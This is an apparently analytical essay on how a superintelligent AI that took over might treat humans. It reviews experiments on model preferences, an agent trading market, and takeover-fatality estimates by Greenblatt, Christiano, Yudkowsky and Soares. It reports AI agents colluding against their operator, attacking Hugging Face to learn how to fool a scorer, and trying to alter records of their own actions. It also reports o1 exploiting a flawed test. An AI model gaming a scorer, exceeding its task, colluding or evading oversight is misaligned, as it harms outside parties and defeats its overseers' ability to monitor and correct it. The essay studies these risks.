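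Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o discounted money steeply for a short delay, and less steeply for each further delay. Thompson's condition for taxing people instead of robbing them assumes a single discount factor, so it doesn't fit this pattern.

These results are disturbing as a guide to how fairly AIs would treat people, but they fall far short of showing indifference. An AI that valued its own wellbeing a thousand times as much as a person's could still give people much more weight than the billionth or trillionth that Christiano and Greenblatt discussed.

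The rankings may also come from how the questions were asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test that compared GPT-4o's answers about 11 countries on two scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale. Mazeika later said that letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

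Equal treatment is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't show how much a model values anyone, because an AI that cared nothing for people would also have no preference between Americans and Pakistanis. The 11-country test didn't examine how a model weighs people against the energy and land they use, which is the tradeoff that matters for a singleton. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks prominent people, companies and countries, and doesn't compare numbers of lives.

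### Whether the rankings affect what models do

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They first ranked outcomes by the preferences of each of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. These rankings predicted an average of 94 per cent of each model's further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, or to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. In one version the outcome ranked high for that model, such as saving the lives of people it favoured, and in the other it ranked low.

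Other models judged the work blind and preferred the version written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges preferred work from models told outright to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better. When winning would fund something harmful, the models did worse, and their work beat work written with no cause attached only 40.5 per cent of the time.

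A model might not believe the sponsor exists, and it could act on a preference in ways other than writing a better essay. Still, the result weakens both the alarming and the comforting readings of the rankings. If a model's stated preference for its own wellbeing doesn't affect its work, its stated concern for human lives may not either. The models wrote worse essays for harmful causes, which is better evidence of some restraint, although Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping.

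### Bargaining on people's behalf

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to the trading world that optimists describe. In December 2025, Anthropic had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each employee an agent with $100 to spend. The agents haggled without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to hand over the goods. Nearly half of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

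Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, some people's agents ran on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

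People with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were doing worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that an AI could strip people of their property through voluntary trades, which would be easier if people thought each trade was fair.

These agents couldn't steal, though. They could get things only by agreement, and they were mostly buying for people who wanted the items. The experiment therefore built in the respect for property that Ricardo's theorem assumes. Its participants were also all volunteers from one AI company. The experiment shows that AI agents can find gains from trade, but it isn't evidence that an AI would choose to trade if it could take what it wanted.

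### Agents that cooperated against a company

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents took something from outside the test that OpenAI had set them. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents computer-security tasks and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

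About 1,200 agents found a way to talk to each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Some joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. At least one agent judged the plan malicious and stayed out.

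The agents cooperated in quite sophisticated ways. One became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others adopted rules for when to stop or veto a piece of work. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances, to get information for the group. This was less selfless for those who believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they shouldn't have.

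Gans assumed that AI agents can't form coalitions. These agents formed one within hours, against the wishes of OpenAI, which was running them. A singleton might need to put more effort into keeping its workers loyal than Gans's model implies, but it would presumably be much better than OpenAI at noticing what they were doing.

The agents had unusually good reasons to help each other. If one found a way to fool the scorer, all the others could use it too, whereas GPT-4o's agents on the grid could gain energy only by taking it from a neighbour. Cooperation over a shared trick doesn't show that AI agents would divide land or electricity peacefully, or that they would cooperate with people. If METR is right about the motive, the agents attacked Hugging Face because it seemed to hold useful information, not out of hostility, and an indifferent AI would treat humanity in much the same way.

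We also don't know how typical these agents were. METR studied only those that had used the message board, and some of their activity was missing from its data. METR had to rely on other AI agents for much of the reading, and says they were often unreliable.

### Relentless problem-solving

In his 2024 MIRI essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky argues that companies will make AI systems relentless by training them to solve hard problems. OpenAI trained its o1 model by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model learned to check its work, notice mistakes and try another approach. In one security test, the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 used a flaw in the test itself to start the program and obtain the answer. Yudkowsky thinks the habits that make a model good at hard problems also make it persist in cases like this. He thinks an easygoing AI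 would be less profitable, so he expects companies to keep training for more persistence.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit his description well. Many had impossible tasks and kept looking for a way round them, and OpenAI describes one of the models involved, an internal one, as highly persistent. But it's not clear that training on hard problems caused this behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether the behaviour came from particular training runs.

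Other evidence is mixed. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, although it always did when the path was safe. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested don't seem relentless, since they had to be told to do their best. This may be because an essay has no single correct answer for training to reward, while a security task has a clear pass mark.

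Persistence at a task is also different from seeking unlimited resources. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and a reliable way to cheat would have been enough for that. Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would take all the Sun's light depends on a further claim, which the incident doesn't test, that at least one of the AI's goals could always benefit from a little more energy.

### Why a singleton might behave differently

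None of these systems has ever had the chance to take everything. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to rule the world but has never been offered the chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku left the hospitals' electricity alone, but that is weak evidence of what a far more capable AI would do with all the electricity on Earth.

The models' training on human writing makes the comparison harder still. Masumori and Ikegami think the agents picked up their concern with survival from human writing, where it is a constant subject. People also write about sharing and guilt, so the agents' kinder behaviour could have the same source. A superintelligence trained in much the same way might keep some of the concern with survival and some of the kindness. There would be less reason to expect either if its developers relied mostly on rewards for solving problems.

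People can also stop today's systems, retrain them or give them low scores. The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check those records for cheating. They evidently considered who might be watching. So when a model behaves well in a test, it may care about people, or it may have learned what its developers reward. This difference would matter only for a singleton, which would no longer have to satisfy anyone.

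## What informed people estimate

A few people who know these arguments well have estimated how likely humans would be to die after an AI takeover. We can't check their estimates against past outcomes, as we can with weather forecasts, because no takeover has ever happened. The estimates are still useful when people explain their reasoning, because we can then find the assumption they disagree about.

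### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed reasoning in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, though he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it, or uploads them when they would still object after thinking it over. He defines extinction as a takeover causing everyone's death, in this broad sense, within 300 years.

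He starts with industrial expansion, which he expects to kill everyone unless the AI has some motive to prevent it:

1. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance of at least a small motive, because the AI cares slightly about people or because somebody else would reward it for sparing them.
2. He sees a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing against rivals. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70.
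3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, which would probably overcome such obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20 per cent to 15, and 0.85 × 0.85 is 72 per cent.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which makes survival slightly more likely again.

He ends up with about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them. The takeover itself adds another 5 per cent, since an AI that is still vulnerable might kill people to stop them fighting back. The total is 24 per cent, or roughly 25. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

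$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Some readers thought Greenblatt had estimated too few deaths from the takeover itself. He was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. One reader objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and an AI doesn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens either, but another reader pointed out that they need foreign buyers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. The readers' argument is stronger, because an AI that can run its own mines and factories needs neither subjects nor customers. But these deaths happen while the AI is still fighting for power, so the 5 per cent doesn't apply to a singleton that already has it.

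### Changing one number

Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets the 15 per cent for extinction through industrial expansion. It equals the chance that the AI has no motive at all to spare people, which is the case in which he expects everyone to die. If that is where the figure comes from, we can change the chance of a small motive, $m$, and leave the other inputs alone. Treating the causes as independent gives

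$$P(\text{extinction}) = 1 - m \times 0.96 \times 0.95$$

The results below are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates by Greenblatt or anyone else.

| Chance of a small motive (m) | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |
| 1% | 99% | 99% |

The first row is close to Greenblatt's own results. The third uses a view that Paul Christiano attributed to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he said were 90 per cent confident that the AI would be almost totally indifferent to people. That figure covers only the AI's own kindness, so the row also assumes that nobody else would offer the AI anything in return for sparing people.

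The other inputs matter much less. Doubling the risks from active motives and from the takeover, while keeping $m$ at 85 per cent, raises the chance of extinction only from 22 to 30 per cent. Someone could therefore agree with Greenblatt about every input except $m$ and still expect almost certain extinction.

### Christiano's causes of death

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was more like 50 per cent than 99. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between rival AIs. He also thought weak AIs might kill many people in order to win, perhaps by carrying out threats, and that some AIs might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre or simply not liking humans very much. He considered each of these three causes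 more likely than an AI that doesn't care about humans at all and kills them incidentally for their resources.

Two of Christiano's causes mostly disappear once one AI is in charge, because it has no rival to fight and isn't weak, although either cause could kill billions of people before then. His 50 per cent estimate mainly concerns a messier world than the one Soares had in mind. Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage.

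Greenblatt took part in the same discussion. He first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction after a takeover about 33 per cent likely. When somebody asked why his figure was so high after he had just given several reasons to expect survival, he answered that it felt more like a third that day. He later edited the comment to give a 40 per cent chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent would.

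His estimate for near-total death fell by more than half even though no takeover had happened that he could learn from, so the change came from rethinking the arguments. The estimate is hard to compare with his 25 per cent for extinction in the later notes because the definitions differ. In the 2023 comment, he didn't count people as killed if an AI preserved their brains and revived them later.

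Both men also think the exact figure matters little. Christiano said he hadn't thought about it much, because the risk of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Greenblatt says that lowering an estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover from 90 per cent to 10 probably shouldn't change what anyone does. One reader of Greenblatt's notes never knew how seriously to take the percentages, and wondered whether we know enough to give a number at all.

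### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's online supplement, under *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title's certainty to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might still save the friend. They give no percentage there, but consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

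Many of the answers in *Resources for Chapter 5* rely on the claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* concludes that people can't stay useful to the AI, so their survival depends entirely on whether it cares about them.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss trade in a world with several AIs. Matthew Barnett expected AIs to respect human property because robbing people would set a bad precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs, and that AIs could similarly keep their promises to each other while taking whatever humans own. The AIs might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both trusted to represent them. People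 couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

One thought experiment, meant to show how unstable human ownership would be, involves a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. The humans would very likely take over, though nobody can say when. This is a good argument that people wouldn't keep control of a world full of superintelligences, but a weaker one that they would die, since the humans could run the city and still feed the mice.

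Yudkowsky and Soares need their second claim to conclude that humans would die rather than only lose power. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for free people to get what they want. Even if the AI would spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on that preference, they expect its other preferences to distort the result. The AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

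So they could think an AI was quite likely to have faint concern and still use a very low $m$. In 2023, Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he didn't count it as survival if the AI replaced existing people with an improved imitation of humanity. Greenblatt thinks that respecting what existing people want is a fairly natural way to care about them, and that an AI is reasonably likely to care a little in this way even without a serious effort at alignment. This disagreement accounts for a large part of the gap between 25 per cent and near-certainty.

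### Is it misleading to say that everyone would die?

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman criticised Yudkowsky's claims on podcasts that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares had said that he cared more about the galaxies. Shulman's concern was that if death isn't nearly certain, saying that it is could frighten people into supporting Soares's priorities for a false reason. Shulman compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill every human.

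Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and he added a line at the top saying so. He acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the wider conclusion also requires an argument that AIs are unlikely to care. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity would die if he meant it would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought such confinement was improbable.

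Shulman replied that even a completely indifferent AI might find people useful for trade or science, or worry about how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. He is right that assuming indifference doesn't settle the matter, as Greenblatt's later comments on his own notes illustrate. Greenblatt estimates a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He estimates a roughly 75 per cent chance that trade would give it a reason to use that much, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

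An indifferent AI has only the second motive. If both conditions were certain to hold, Greenblatt's figure would imply a 25 per cent chance that trade gave the AI no reason to spare anyone. If there were only a 50 per cent chance that both held, that figure would rise to about 62 per cent. Soares would put it much higher, but he and Greenblatt would then disagree about distant buyers, not about what indifference means.

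One of Greenblatt's readers gave trade at most a 50 per cent chance of saving people from something like death. The reader argued that an AI wouldn't yet know which buyers existed or what they wanted, so storing scans of people would keep the most options open. The AI could sell the scans both to buyers who cared about humans and to those who were only curious about them. Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want something people consider nearly as bad as death. But a buyer who only wants a specimen has no reason to pay for keeping people alive, so the storage argument still has some merit.

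On the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025, Soares again said that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs don't care about them at all and use the world's resources for their own ends. The book's title leaves out that condition, so it is harder to defend against Shulman's complaint than the essay is. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue separately, though, that AIs are unlikely to care about people.

### What surveys ask instead

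The best-known surveys of larger groups don't cover what would happen to humans after a takeover. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of those who answered said 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Two researchers could both put the chance of an AI takeover at 5 per cent and still disagree completely about how people would fare under a singleton. One might be sure that the AI would kill everyone, and the other that it would keep everyone alive but powerless.

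The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. They did not have to assume a takeover, so even these questions combine the chance of losing control with the consequences.

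In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked more specifically about extinction. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. These figures don't separate the chance of an AI takeover from the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction. An expert could reach 3 per cent by giving a takeover a 3 per cent chance and assuming it would certainly kill everyone, or by giving it a 12 per cent chance and using Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction afterwards.

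Published figures for existential risk are no easier to convert. *AGI catastrophe and takeover* explains that extinction is narrower than existential risk, which can include permanent disempowerment, and that takeover is broader, because it could in theory leave humanity better off. Informal estimates of "doom" have the same problem. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small online poll, 21 people answered a question about what the word meant, and about 80 per cent didn't count disempowerment. Their estimates of doom would therefore leave out disempowerment, which AI Impacts deliberately included. To learn what people expect from a singleton, researchers would have to ask them to assume a takeover and estimate what share of humanity it would kill.
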